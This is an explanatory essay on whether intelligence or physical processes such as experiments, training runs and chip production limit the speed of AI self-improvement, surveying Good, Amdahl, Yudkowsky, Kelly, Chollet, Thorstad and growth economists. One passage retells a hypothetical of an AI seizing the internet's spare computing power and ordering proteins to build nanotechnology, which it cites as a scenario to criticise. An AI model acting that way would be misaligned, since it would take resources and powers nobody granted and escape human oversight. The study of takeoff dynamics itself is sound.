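# Whether intelligence or physical processes limit the speed of AI self-improvement

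## What the question asks

Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI systems to develop more capable AI systems, which then contribute more to developing their successors. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) mentions two small early cases. A 2016 project used AI to find better procedures for training neural networks, and in 2022 an AI system designed a more efficient way to multiply matrices, the operation that takes up most of a neural network's computing time. The practice has since become ordinary. According to company figures cited in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), AI systems wrote over 80% of the approved code at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025.

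Researchers disagree about how much AI systems could speed up AI progress by doing the research themselves. Some think progress depends mainly on good ideas and judgement, so a large supply of artificial researchers would accelerate it. Others think it depends mainly on processes that more intelligence cannot speed up much, such as experiments, training runs, data collection and building chip factories. The answer affects how much time governments and companies would have to react to each new generation of systems.

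### How a better model comes about

A better model usually starts with an idea, such as a change to the network's structure or a new mix of training data. Researchers write code for it, try it on a small model and compare the result with what they had before. If the idea works, they run larger tests. Meanwhile other staff collect or make data, including ordinary text, worked examples from experts, and practice problems whose answers a program can check. Once the company settles on a design, it trains the full model on many thousands of chips, which can take three months or more. Then it evaluates the model on test problems and in use, and the results help it decide what to try next.

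Cognitive labour is the thinking that goes into research, whether people or AI systems do it. It includes choosing the idea, designing the test, writing the code, reading the results and deciding what to do about them. The rest of the work is physical. However good the thinking, chips still have to carry out the calculations that produce a trained model, and where data come from people or laboratories, somebody has to answer the questions or run the instruments.

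The division is imperfect, because an AI system's thinking also runs on chips. Developers therefore split their computing power, or compute, between several uses. Training compute is used to train a model. Experiment compute is used to test research ideas, as distinct from the final training of a model for release. Inference compute is used to run existing models, including those that do research. The final training run gets most of the public attention but can be a small part of the total. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate by Josh You that OpenAI used only 10% of its 2024 research and development compute for final training runs and 90% for experiments. The researchers found no public data on the share used by AI systems doing research.

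### Good's argument, and the two kinds of progress

The British mathematician I. J. Good wrote in a 1959 report, *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, that an "explosion" would follow once a machine was good enough to design a better one. The usual statement of this idea comes from Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one "that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, Good argued, such a machine could design a better machine, and there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion".

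Good's argument covers designing a better machine, but not building it or finding out whether the design works. He knew that both mattered, since in the same paper he expected the first such machine to be extremely expensive and its design to depend on "speculation, theory, and experiment". Cunningham and colleagues single out the word "unquestionably". In their models, even fully automated research can fail to produce an explosion, either because good ideas become harder to find or because some other input holds the process back. An input that limits the whole process, however much the others improve, is called a bottleneck.

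Writers also use "intelligence explosion" to mean different things. Cunningham and colleagues reserve it for the mathematical case in which capabilities go to infinity in finite time. Chan and colleagues use it for AI-driven progress that compresses years of advances into months or less. The dispute about physical limits mostly concerns a less exact meaning, a period in which AI systems improve AI and each advance makes the next one come sooner.

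Such a period could come from progress in software, hardware or both. Software progress means better algorithms, code, data and research methods, which get more out of the chips a company already has. Hardware progress means better chips or more of them. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, divides hardware progress into chip technology and chip production, and compares the delays for all three. Training a new leading model takes about three months. Bringing a new chip technology into factories and making a stock of the chips takes many months, and building new factories takes years.

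A software intelligence explosion is an intelligence explosion driven by better algorithms alone, with the stock of chips held fixed. It gets most of the attention because it could begin without building new chip factories or data centers. It would still require experiments, training runs and data collection, all of which take time.

### Four kinds of physical limit

"Physical limits" covers at least four different things, and they respond to different remedies.

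A process may take a fixed amount of time. Concrete sets and cells divide at their own pace, and a training run must complete its steps in order. In AI development, Ord says that redesigning a scaffold (the program around a model that feeds it tasks and tools) takes seconds, designing a better way to train takes months, and developing a successor to the lithography that prints today's finest chips takes decades. He doubts that the quick cycles of improvement could sustain progress alone, since each improves only a small part of the system and would soon run out of improvements to make.

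Equipment may also limit how many trials can run at once, even if each trial is quick. A laboratory with room for ten experiments at a time would need 100 hours to run a thousand one-hour experiments.

Scarce resources can also limit the speed of self-improvement. The amount of human-written text is finite, as is the number of advanced chips available at any moment. The number of chips also determines how many experiments can run in parallel.

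Last, physics limits how far technology can improve. Forethought gives the example of Landauer's limit, the minimum energy that ordinary, irreversible computation must use. It roughly estimates that chips could still improve about a millionfold before reaching that limit. Other limits are much closer. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the low-level programs that carry out calculations on a chip. If a kernel already runs at 50% of the maximum possible efficiency, no researcher can more than double its efficiency.

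| Limit | Does money relax it? | Does parallel work? | Does cleverness? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed duration | Only where faster equipment exists | No; a second run does not finish the first one sooner | Yes, if a shorter run would do, or none |
| Few trials at once | Yes, by adding equipment | Only if the equipment grows too | Yes, through smaller trials and better choices among them |
| Scarce stock | Partly; one buyer can outbid others, but new supply takes time | No; more researchers share the same stock | Yes, by using less of it or finding a substitute |
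| Ceiling set by physics | No | No | Not the ceiling itself, though a new design can escape the limits of an old one |

Intelligence helps with three of the four, so identifying a slow or scarce input does not settle the argument. The answer also depends on how much of that input a much better researcher would still need. The amount is unlikely to be zero. Ord observes that even an optimal reasoner would have to perform experiments to gain knowledge.

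### What waiting does to a speed-up

The standard tool for this problem comes from computer design. Amdahl (1967), an engineer at IBM, argued against the view that large gains in computing would have to come from linking many processors together. He reported that about 40% of the instructions computers executed managed data, and that this work seemed to have to happen in sequence. Even if engineers cut this overhead by half or slightly more, what remained would limit the speedup from parallel processing to a factor of five to seven.

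His paper has no equation. The formula that people now call Amdahl's law appears in Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*. Let *p* be the share of the original time that can go faster, *s* the share that cannot (so that *s* + *p* = 1), and *N* the factor by which the first share speeds up. Then

speed-up = 1 / (*s* + *p*/*N*).

Suppose a company takes 100 days to get from one model to the next, 60 of them spent thinking and 40 waiting for experiments and training, with no overlap. If AI systems do the thinking a thousand times faster, the 60 days shrink to about an hour and a half. The 40 days of waiting don't change, so the cycle takes just over 40 days and the speed-up is about 2.5. Thinking only ten times faster would already give a 46-day cycle and a speed-up of about 2.2, and even infinitely fast thinking would give a speed-up of only 2.5.

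This is the core of the case for physical limits, and the arithmetic is correct, but the assumption that the waiting stays at 40 days may not hold. A better researcher might see in advance that half of the experiments were pointless, or get the same information from smaller ones. If that halves the waiting, the cycle falls to 20 days and the speed-up rises to 5. If it cuts the waiting to 4 days, the speed-up is nearly 25. Once thinking takes almost no time, the speed-up depends almost entirely on how much waiting better thinking can remove, and thinking even faster adds very little by itself.

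Amdahl saw something similar in his own field. He conceded that designers had overcome one obstacle after another, but found it hard to foresee how they would overcome the next: "If it were easy they would not have been left as bottlenecks."

Gustafson made a different objection, that Amdahl's formula assumes a problem of fixed size, while people with bigger computers generally run bigger problems. His group at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, had a machine with 1,024 processors and three simulation programs in which the sequential share was between 0.4% and 0.8%. For those programs, Amdahl's formula gives speed-ups of roughly 110 to 200. Gustafson reported more than 1,000 for each, because he held the running time constant and asked how much more work got done.

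AI developers could use fast thinking in the same way. They could keep the 100-day cycle and fit 60,000 days' worth of thought into its 60 thinking days, so that each new model embodied far more research than the last. But while a thousand times more work makes a simulation finer, a thousand times more thought about the results of the same 40 days of experiments might not yield a thousand times the improvement. It may yield very little if the researchers lacked experiments.

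### When ideas get harder to find

Progress can also slow because the easy discoveries are made first, which is neither a lack of intelligence nor a physical delay. Chan and colleagues cite research by Bloom and colleagues (2020) showing that fields including computer hardware, agriculture and drug development have needed more and more researchers to maintain the same rate of progress. A company with brilliant artificial researchers and idle chips could face these diminishing returns too. Growth models address whether a growing AI workforce can overcome them.

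Tasks that AI systems cannot yet do count as a limit of intelligence. If research still needs a kind of human judgement that AI systems lack, they are missing a cognitive ability. This can lengthen the schedule just as a physical delay would. If people must still do 6 of the 60 days of thinking at their own pace, the cycle takes 46 days instead of 40.

### Acceleration, speed and extent

People who ask whether AI progress will "explode" may be asking whether it keeps accelerating, how fast it gets, or how far it goes before it stops. Forethought treats these questions separately, and the 100-day example shows why. Cutting the cycle to 40 days speeds up progress once, but progress doesn't keep accelerating if every later cycle also takes 40 days and brings the same proportional gain. The change could still be large. If each cycle doubles algorithmic efficiency, halving the training compute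 needed to reach a given capability, a year of 100-day cycles multiplies efficiency by about 13, and a year of 40-day cycles by more than 500.

Progress keeps accelerating only if later cycles are shorter than earlier ones or bring bigger gains. Ord calls the length of one cycle the generation time, and considers what happens if it cannot fall below some minimum. If each cycle still improves the system by the same proportion, growth settles at a constant rate, which could be very high. If the gains per cycle keep growing, progress keeps accelerating. It still cannot become infinite by any given date, because only finitely many cycles fit before then and each adds a finite amount. A minimum generation time therefore rules out an intelligence explosion in the strict mathematical sense that Cunningham and colleagues use, but not one in the ordinary sense.

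A ceiling limits how far progress goes, whatever its pace. Ord thinks a plausible course would include both a speed limit and a ceiling. Growth would start at the pace of human research, accelerate as AI systems take over and the cycles shorten, continue at a fast, steady rate once the cycles can't get any shorter, and finally plateau. Forethought points out that a more distant ceiling is also likely to mean a higher top speed, because progress has more time to accelerate. In one of its scenarios, progress starts no faster than it was from 2020 to 2024, because the software and chip-technology loops are too weak and everything has to wait for factories, but it eventually becomes extremely fast.

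## The case that intelligence is the main limit

Human researchers have improved almost everything they work with except their own brains. An AI system that is good at AI research could improve the system doing the research, and people who regard intelligence as the main limit expect this to make a large difference. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued for this in *Recursive Self-Improvement*, a December 2008 blog post. He thought that a process good at developing other processes would either stall or take off when applied to itself, and that it was extremely unlikely to continue at anything like the pace of human progress.

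### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

The argument depends on reinvestment. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, another 2008 post, Yudkowsky imagines a friend who buys a $10,000 bond and spends the $500 it pays each year, so his income never grows. If he reinvested the interest at the same rate, his holdings would double in about 14 years.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, applies this to thinking. A system earns returns on cognitive reinvestment when it spends cognitive labour on getting larger, faster or better-designed minds, which then supply more cognitive labour. He explains the possible outcomes with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. The key number, *k*, is how many new neutrons each neutron leads to on average. Below 1 the reaction dies away, and above 1 it grows. Yudkowsky sketches three futures for AI to match:

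- With *k* below 1, AI progress fizzles, because each gain needs exponentially more work than the last. Suppose a million units of work bring an improvement equal to their logarithm, 6. Adding those 6 units to the million raises the improvement only to 6.000003.
- With *k* slightly above 1, AI speeds up economic growth gradually. No single system contributes more than a tiny part of the world's progress. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to the economist Robin Hanson.
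- With *k* far above 1, an AI system improves itself much faster than people could improve it, and an intelligence explosion follows.

The reactor also shows how delay slows growth. Its *k* of 1.0006 exceeded 1 only because of the 0.6% of neutrons that arrived late, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. With the same *k* and no late neutrons, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky's explosion therefore needs high returns that the AI system can reinvest promptly, without waiting for new chip factories. He thinks it could do so by rewriting its software or getting access to more existing hardware. But if each software improvement has to wait for a training run, growth is slower, however large the returns are.

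The choice between stalling and taking off is also less stark than the 2008 post suggested. In comments under *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky described recursion as a change from *y* = F(*t*), where ability *y* depends only on the time *t*, to *dy/dt* = F(*y*), where the speed of improvement depends on the ability already reached. If F(*y*) is proportional to *y*, ability grows exponentially. If it is proportional to *y*², ability becomes infinite by a definite date. If F(*y*) has a maximum, ability can never rise by more than a fixed amount per year. Yudkowsky accepted that such a process "can bottleneck for a billion years" and that most AI systems wouldn't take off. His example was a compiler, a program that turns code into machine instructions. It can make itself faster once, but the faster version produces the same output. One commenter replied that it was an open question which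 AI systems would do better.

Ord's minimum generation time allows for steady growth that neither stalls nor keeps accelerating. That growth could still be very fast, so it counts more against Yudkowsky's view that growth will do one or the other than against his expectation of great speed.

### What human evolution suggests

Yudkowsky expects high returns largely because of evidence from human evolution. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008), he points out that humans and chimpanzees share 95% of their genetic material and separated only a few million years ago, yet their brains differ enormously in what they can do. He offers as a guess that one improvement led to another. The 2013 report adds that if better minds became exponentially harder to produce, the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* should have taken far longer than the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, but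 it did not take ten times as long.

Yudkowsky argues that farming, science and computers each made further discoveries easier, but nobody could use those discoveries to enlarge their brain or speed up their neurons. An AI system could make the equivalent changes to itself, so he expects it to grow much faster than anything in human history.

The evolutionary evidence is suggestive but hard to use. Yudkowsky himself calls the comparison of intervals "incredibly oversimplified". Years are a poor measure of selection for intelligence, which may have been stronger in some periods than in others. The sample is also biased, as Yudkowsky discusses in a separate section, because only a species whose brains improved could ask the question.

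This evidence is also hard to use for predicting speed. *Homo sapiens* is roughly 300,000 years old, but farming began only about 12,000 years ago. Better brains had enormous effects, and most came after a long accumulation of people, knowledge and tools. AI systems would start with much of that knowledge, so they might not have to repeat the wait. But evolution had no designer who could foresee which changes would work, so it cannot be used to estimate how many experiments such a designer would need.

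### Seven possible brakes, and the answers to them

In *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, the AI researchers Loosemore and Goertzel (2011) dealt with physical limits more directly. They took the futurist Anders Sandberg's list of seven factors that might limit an explosion and tried to show that none would prevent one. They assumed an AI system able to compete with the best human AI researchers, and asked whether it could lead to systems 100 or 1,000 times as capable. They set no deadline for this, and considered even a rise that took a century to be an explosion of sorts.

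| Possible brake | Their answer | What follows for speed |
|---|---|---|
| Economic growth and available investment | Companies and governments would pay for the work once human-level AI was near | Money would be plentiful, but turning it into chips takes time |
| Slow experiments | Better researchers would find faster ones | The gain depends on how much faster |
| Software too complex to improve | The system could run the same software on faster hardware | Progress would wait for the hardware |
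| Too little hardware | Few copies could run at first, and more as costs fell | A slow start, of unstated length |
| Limited communication between or within systems | Research divides into separate problems, and signals could travel much faster than in a brain | Little delay at first, if the problems really are separate |
| The speed of light | Electronic signals could be a thousand times faster than the brain's before distance mattered | A large one-off gain over the brain |

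Sandberg listed economic growth and investment separately, so his list has seven items. Loosemore and Goertzel added the possibility that human-level intelligence needs quantum computers. They saw no evidence for this and thought it would at worst cause a delay while engineers developed suitable machines.

Several of these answers rely on chips being much faster than neurons. Today's AI systems already run on chips, so they can't gain anything more by moving from neurons to silicon. It was reasonable to count on that gain when human-level AI was hypothetical.

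Loosemore and Goertzel accept that adding people can't speed up every experiment, but they think many delays depend on who designs the experiment. Someone studying how to make chips might wait for a silicon crystal to grow, while a better researcher might get the same information from tiny, quick experiments. They also argue that laboratories are short of good scientists, and that it would be an odd coincidence if experiments were also already as fast as they could be. If the world had twice as many scientists, they reason, some of them would surely invent faster methods.

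This is a good argument that experiments can still get faster, but a weaker one about what limits research. A laboratory with a fixed budget will normally divide it so that the last dollar spent on staff helps about as much as the last dollar spent on equipment. It is then no coincidence that both are scarce. Doubling the staff would help, but with the same equipment, a thousand times as many staff might help only slightly more than ten times as many.

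Loosemore and Goertzel suggest that a system 1,000 times as capable as a person might bring a thousand years of science in one year, but only if "the speed of physical experimentation did not become a significant factor". The two sides disagree about whether it would become one.

### Getting more from each experiment

*Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, a more recent reply on the website of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also grants that thinking a thousand times faster need not mean producing technology a thousand times faster. Its example, a simple case of Amdahl's law, is a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours on horseback. A car ten times faster than the horse only cuts the trip to 72 minutes.

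The page then argues that thought can replace much of the waiting. Researchers can notice that old data already contain the answer, or find a quicker test that is just as reliable. They can run many quick, unreliable tests in parallel, or combine several experiments and do the extra work of separating the results. They can build faster equipment. They can also design something that works whichever of their ten best guesses is right, and skip the test. Good researchers already do all of these things, which makes the argument more persuasive than a general appeal to superior intelligence. However, the page doesn't estimate how much waiting these methods would remove.

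If Anyone Builds It offers the Human Genome Project as evidence. The project's planners expected it to take 15 years and cost $3 billion. Researchers kept improving their methods and equipment, mapped most of the genome in the last two years, and finished two years early and $300 million under budget. The whole project still took 13 years, only about 1.15 times faster than planned, because the improvements came too late to make up for the slow years spent developing them. Faster researchers would presumably have shortened those years too, but the example doesn't show by how much.

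Its other main example is Einstein. The page puts the wait for new data to test general relativity at eight years, until the solar eclipse of 1919, and argues that the wait did not slow progress because the theory already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit. (Einstein completed the theory in 1915. The eight years run from 1911, when he first predicted how far the Sun bends starlight and got half the correct value.) Existing data do not always favour the better theory so clearly. In his introduction to a 2026 interview with the mathematician Terence Tao, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel gives the example of Copernicus, who put the Sun at the centre but gave the planets circular orbits. Copernicus's predictions were less accurate than those of Ptolemy's older, Earth-centred model. Patel notes that it can take decades or longer to confirm a correct idea.

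### The comparison with mathematics

Patel has nevertheless become one of the more prominent supporters of the view that automated researchers would speed up AI progress enormously. Earlier in 2026 he thought superintelligence was most of a decade away. By November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he expected AI systems to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best human experts in every field by 2030.

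Patel's main evidence is how suddenly AI systems became good at mathematics. In 2023 they could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 they reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. In 2026 OpenAI announced that its system had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous open questions, after 88 hours of work. Patel attributes this progress to the fact that mathematical answers can be checked, which lets a system practice thousands of times. He thinks the results of AI research can also be checked.

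In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel gives examples of what researchers can measure: how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether a model trained only on text from before 1700 can work out general relativity. A critic, Cindy Wu, had objected that most of the difficulty is in choosing a measure that systems can't cheat. Patel answers that real advances show up on many measures at once. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, came from work on translation and also proved good at generating images.

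Patel quotes another objection from Ord, who says that AI systems are starting to automate proof but that there is very little evidence they can ask powerful questions or find new fields. Patel replies that they have solved a Millennium Prize problem without those abilities. He also thinks the abilities matter less in AI research, because mathematicians want to understand something, while AI companies mostly want a recipe that works, even if nobody knows why. Patel reports the AI researcher Sholto Douglas's argument that people could have invented the transformer two years earlier, because many of the ideas already existed. If so, a system better at connecting ideas might have saved two years. However, this is only one case, and the right combination is easier to see in hindsight.

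The comparison between mathematics and AI research is weakest on how much computing it takes to check a result. A computer can often check a formal proof with little computing, but nobody can measure a new model's error on unseen text until the model has been trained, which can be expensive. By Patel's account, he and his collaborators spent up to perhaps $100,000 on computing to compare the training data and network designs of 2019 to 2026. Mathematics may also be a favourable case to generalise from, since Patel said in a 2026 interview with Grant Sanderson, who makes mathematics videos, that AI had progressed faster there than in any other field.

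In a passage quoted on the economist Noah Smith's blog, Noahpinion, Patel also estimates that each automated researcher would do about 50 times as much work in a week as a person. He puts AI systems at about ten times human speed, and they don't stop at night or at weekends. With a 40-hour human week, the figure would be 42. The resulting progress could be much smaller than the increase in work.

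How much smaller depends partly on what kind of research AI systems can do. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, the AI researcher Lambert (2026) expects them to surpass people within a few years at the engineering needed to use many chips together. He thinks this will make experiments far easier without making the resulting models very different in nature. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI system that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps to pick apples. Many researchers have observed that such systems currently find only the easy improvements, or low-hanging fruit. Patel thinks AI research is full of easy improvements, so the pace could rise sharply until they run out. One reader who discussed the model suggests that autonomous AI research could then have diminishing returns, and that companies would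 still want human researchers unless AI systems could do the whole job.

### Institutions and tools

Hanson made a more general objection in his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarises his view that progress comes from many people improving many technologies, each of which makes others possible. Gears led to steam engines, and steam engines to railways, without any single mind having to be much cleverer than those before it. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post *Recursion, Magic* added that computers had already made people much better at office work, including making better computer tools. People have long used tools to improve tools without causing an explosion.

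Yudkowsky answers that all those improvements were made by brains that stayed the same. That is a real difference, but it doesn't show that individual brains were the scarce input. A stronger answer is that AI systems could form institutions of their own. Loosemore and Goertzel point out that people have to train every new expert from childhood, whereas a company could copy an expert AI system any number of times. Patel similarly argued in *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025) that the biggest advantages of AI workers would be collective, since companies can copy and merge them.

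Hanson's objection therefore applies more to a lone brilliant machine than to a company running a million copies of one. It is uncertain how well the copies would work together. Noahpinion reports that the technology writer Ramez Naam thinks swarms of AI agents are less effective than many people believe. The institutions behind human progress also include laboratories, suppliers and factories, which are much harder to copy than an AI expert. A company can start another copy of an AI chip designer as soon as it has the computing power to run it, but building another chip factory takes years.

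## The case that physical and other non-cognitive limits set the pace

People who think physical limits set the pace mostly accept that machines may become more intelligent than humans, but doubt that this would make progress very fast, because much of the work between an idea and a result isn't thinking.

### Results take calendar time

In *Thinkism*, a 2008 essay on his website The Technium, Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, attacked the belief, which he called thinkism, that one only has to think about a problem smartly enough to solve it. Kelly asked readers to suppose that a smarter-than-human AI appeared on 12 February 2045, the futurist Ray Kurzweil's 97th birthday. He expected "not much" to happen the next day.

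Kelly was answering a story in which an AI takes over the internet's spare computing power within hours, works out how proteins fold in a few more, and orders custom proteins from laboratories by email. Two days later the proteins arrive and assemble themselves into a device that can build nanotechnology. Kelly replied that nobody, however intelligent, could learn how cells age just by reading the existing literature, because it doesn't contain enough data. Someone has to run the experiments, and experiments on living things take days, months or years. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Simulations can run quickly, but researchers still have to test them against real cells, and those tests can go only as fast as the cells do.

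This is a good argument against an overnight transformation, but it is weaker against a fast one. Kelly had "no doubt" that a very intelligent AI could accelerate science, though he didn't estimate by how much. His examples come from biology and particle physics, whereas most experiments in AI research run on computers. How long those take depends on the size of the experiment and the chips available, not on anything like a cell's metabolism.

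### Intelligence and its surroundings

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, made a broader argument in his 2017 essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. He disputed the idea that intelligence belongs to a brain alone. In a summary quoted in Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, he described a brain as one piece of a system that includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture. At present, Chollet wrote, "our environment, not our brain, is acting as the bottleneck to our intelligence". If so, a better brain in the same surroundings would achieve little more.

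Chollet also thought that civilisation already improves itself, since scientists build tools and theories that help later scientists. But he judged that science advances at a roughly steady pace, even though the number of scientists and their spending have grown exponentially.

Yudkowsky replied within weeks, in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Chollet had complained that believers in an explosion treat intelligence as a superpower with almost supernatural effects. Yudkowsky answered that this was a good description of a human from a chimpanzee's perspective. He also pointed out that programs had recently and rapidly become much better at the board game Go without redesigning themselves.

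The chimpanzee comparison shows that brains matter a great deal, but not that surroundings matter little, since people had modern brains long before they had farming. Go is an unusually easy case because a program can play against itself and needs only the rules from the outside world. AI research lies in between, because an AI system would inherit much of human culture but still need computers to run experiments on.

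### Thorstad's objections to sustained growth

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2022) challenges the claim that the intelligence of self-improving AI will keep accelerating until it exceeds ours by orders of magnitude. Even steady exponential growth may be too slow for that. If intelligence doubled every two years, it would take 20 years to grow a thousandfold. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, by contrast, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months, and approaches infinity at 18 months. Thorstad thinks such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and he gives several reasons to expect slower growth.

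Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States, but in the 2000s it produced less than one. Chip makers kept to Moore's law, the doubling of hardware capacity about every two years, only by putting far more labour and capital into research, whose productivity fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Artificial researchers might cope better with large amounts of knowledge, but he argues that they would also run out of easy discoveries, because the difficulty lies in the problems themselves.

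Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks begins with software, where the slowest parts of an algorithm limit its speed, as in Amdahl's law. Some parts, such as search procedures, may already be close to the best possible. Better AI also requires energy, mined materials, equipment and factories, and any one of these could delay the whole process if it stayed slow. He accepts that people could speed up each of them, but finds it implausible that all would become thousands of times more efficient overnight.

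Physical constraints make this worse. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom. Packing more of them into the same area also requires more power, which can overheat the circuits.

Last, he argues that intelligence grows more slowly than computing power. He cites research by Neil Thompson and colleagues on chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration. In each field, exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

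Thorstad then examines two philosophers' arguments for an intelligence explosion. David Chalmers proposed that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. His evidence was that Alan Turing, who was only somewhat more capable than an average person, designed a computer, while an average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is one observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. Bostrom assumed that improvement gets easier as a system becomes more intelligent, partly because he thought capacity had doubled every 18 months with roughly constant effort, when in fact the effort had grown enormously.

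The argument from performance is the weakest of these, because it depends on the scale used to measure performance. Thompson and colleagues measured chess and Go in Elo points. Every extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten, so a linear rise in Elo is an exponential rise in the odds.

The argument from harder ideas is better, but it doesn't settle how fast AI systems could advance. An eighteenfold rise in effort over 43 years is only about 7% a year, and a company could increase its artificial workforce much faster. Thorstad himself says that falling research productivity may not seriously threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge". His case is strong against growth that continues through many orders of magnitude, but AI systems might still make several years of progress in one year before growth slowed.

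### Weak links

Economists have a more exact version of the bottleneck argument. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) starts from William Baumol's observation that when one industry becomes much more productive, its products get cheaper and its share of the economy often shrinks. Industries that improve more slowly take up more of people's spending, so overall growth comes to depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

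This happens when tasks are complements, meaning that more of one cannot make up for too little of another. For example, a second engine cannot make up for a car's missing brakes. Economists call the scarce tasks weak links. The idea is also known as the O-ring theory, after the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 (Conversable Economist, *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least*, 2026).

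The share of research tasks that AI systems can do is a poor guide to how much they speed up the research. Suppose a project consists of 100 tasks done in sequence, and AI systems make 90 of them instantaneous. The project becomes ten times faster if the other ten tasks took a tenth of the original time, but only twice as fast if they took half.

Aghion and colleagues applied the same reasoning to research. In their model, automating some research tasks once boosts research but leaves long-run growth unchanged if new ideas keep getting harder to find, because the human researchers who do the remaining tasks still limit progress. Growth rises if automation continues, because the same number of people can concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks.

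The result changes completely when machines do every research task. Let *A* be the stock of ideas, *K* the stock of machines, and *φ* a number for how much existing ideas help people or machines to find new ones. The rate at which new ideas appear is then

d*A*/d*t* = *K* × *A*^*φ*.

More ideas make the economy richer, a richer economy builds more machines, and the machines produce more ideas. If *φ* is above zero, the stock of ideas becomes infinite by a definite date. So the model allows an explosion in the strict mathematical sense, but with weak links this happens only if all the tasks are automated. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* relies on this difference between automating most tasks and automating all of them.

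### The historical evidence

Charles Jones, one of the three economists, has since developed the argument furthest. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he points out that US growth has stayed at roughly 2% a year for 150 years, even as people introduced electric light, the combustion engine, antibiotics, computers and the internet, several of which automated parts of research. Jones says that a desktop computer now gives each of us 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, but we aren't 100 million times more productive. For example, people still have to decide which matrix to invert, even though a computer can do the inversion almost instantly.

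If computing could easily replace other inputs, its share of income should have grown as it became plentiful. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, report that the share of US business income paid to computers and related technology rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0%. Computers became so cheap that their owners earned a smaller share of income despite having vastly more of them. Economists would expect this if other inputs had become the scarce ones.

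Jones and Tonetti also calculate how much output would rise if some tasks suddenly became infinitely productive and nothing else changed. It would rise by a factor of (1/(1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ)), where *s* is the tasks' share of GDP before the change and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another.

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Gain in GDP from infinitely productive software (2% of GDP) | Gain from infinitely productive cognitive labour (a third of GDP) |
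|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.7% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |
| 1 | No limit | No limit |

Their preferred value is 0.3, which gives a gain of about 19% for cognitive labour. They base it on estimates of how easily capital replaces labour, most of which are well below 1. The small gain is less surprising given that the calculation leaves out anything the unlimited thinkers might discover. New medicines, machines or ways of automating other tasks would count as further changes.

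Jones and Tonetti estimated that if businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, at least 87% of productivity growth up to 2023 would have disappeared, even with continued improvement in the machines they already used. (Productivity here means output beyond what extra labour and capital explain.) The estimate is rough because they asked ChatGPT which tasks businesses had automated and when. If the true rate of automation was half of what ChatGPT reported, their minimum estimate of how much faster machines improved than workers each year falls from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1.

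The 87% figure supports both sides. It shows that better machines achieve little if the set of tasks they do stays fixed, but it also suggests that most growth came from people automating one weak link after another.

Jones does not claim that weak links will limit growth forever. In a talk, he sums up the result of a simulation he ran with Tonetti as "Growth could indeed explode — but slowly!" In the simulated economy, automation helps to produce ideas, and those ideas allow more automation. If automation continues at its historical pace, incomes in 2060 are only 13% higher than they would be with constant growth. If all machines improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040. Incomes then become infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

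Critics mostly dispute the timing. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), on the blog Bayesian Investor, forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040, assuming that automation will come earlier than Jones is willing to consider. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes much of the wider disagreement to how seriously economists take weak links.

### From the economy to AI research

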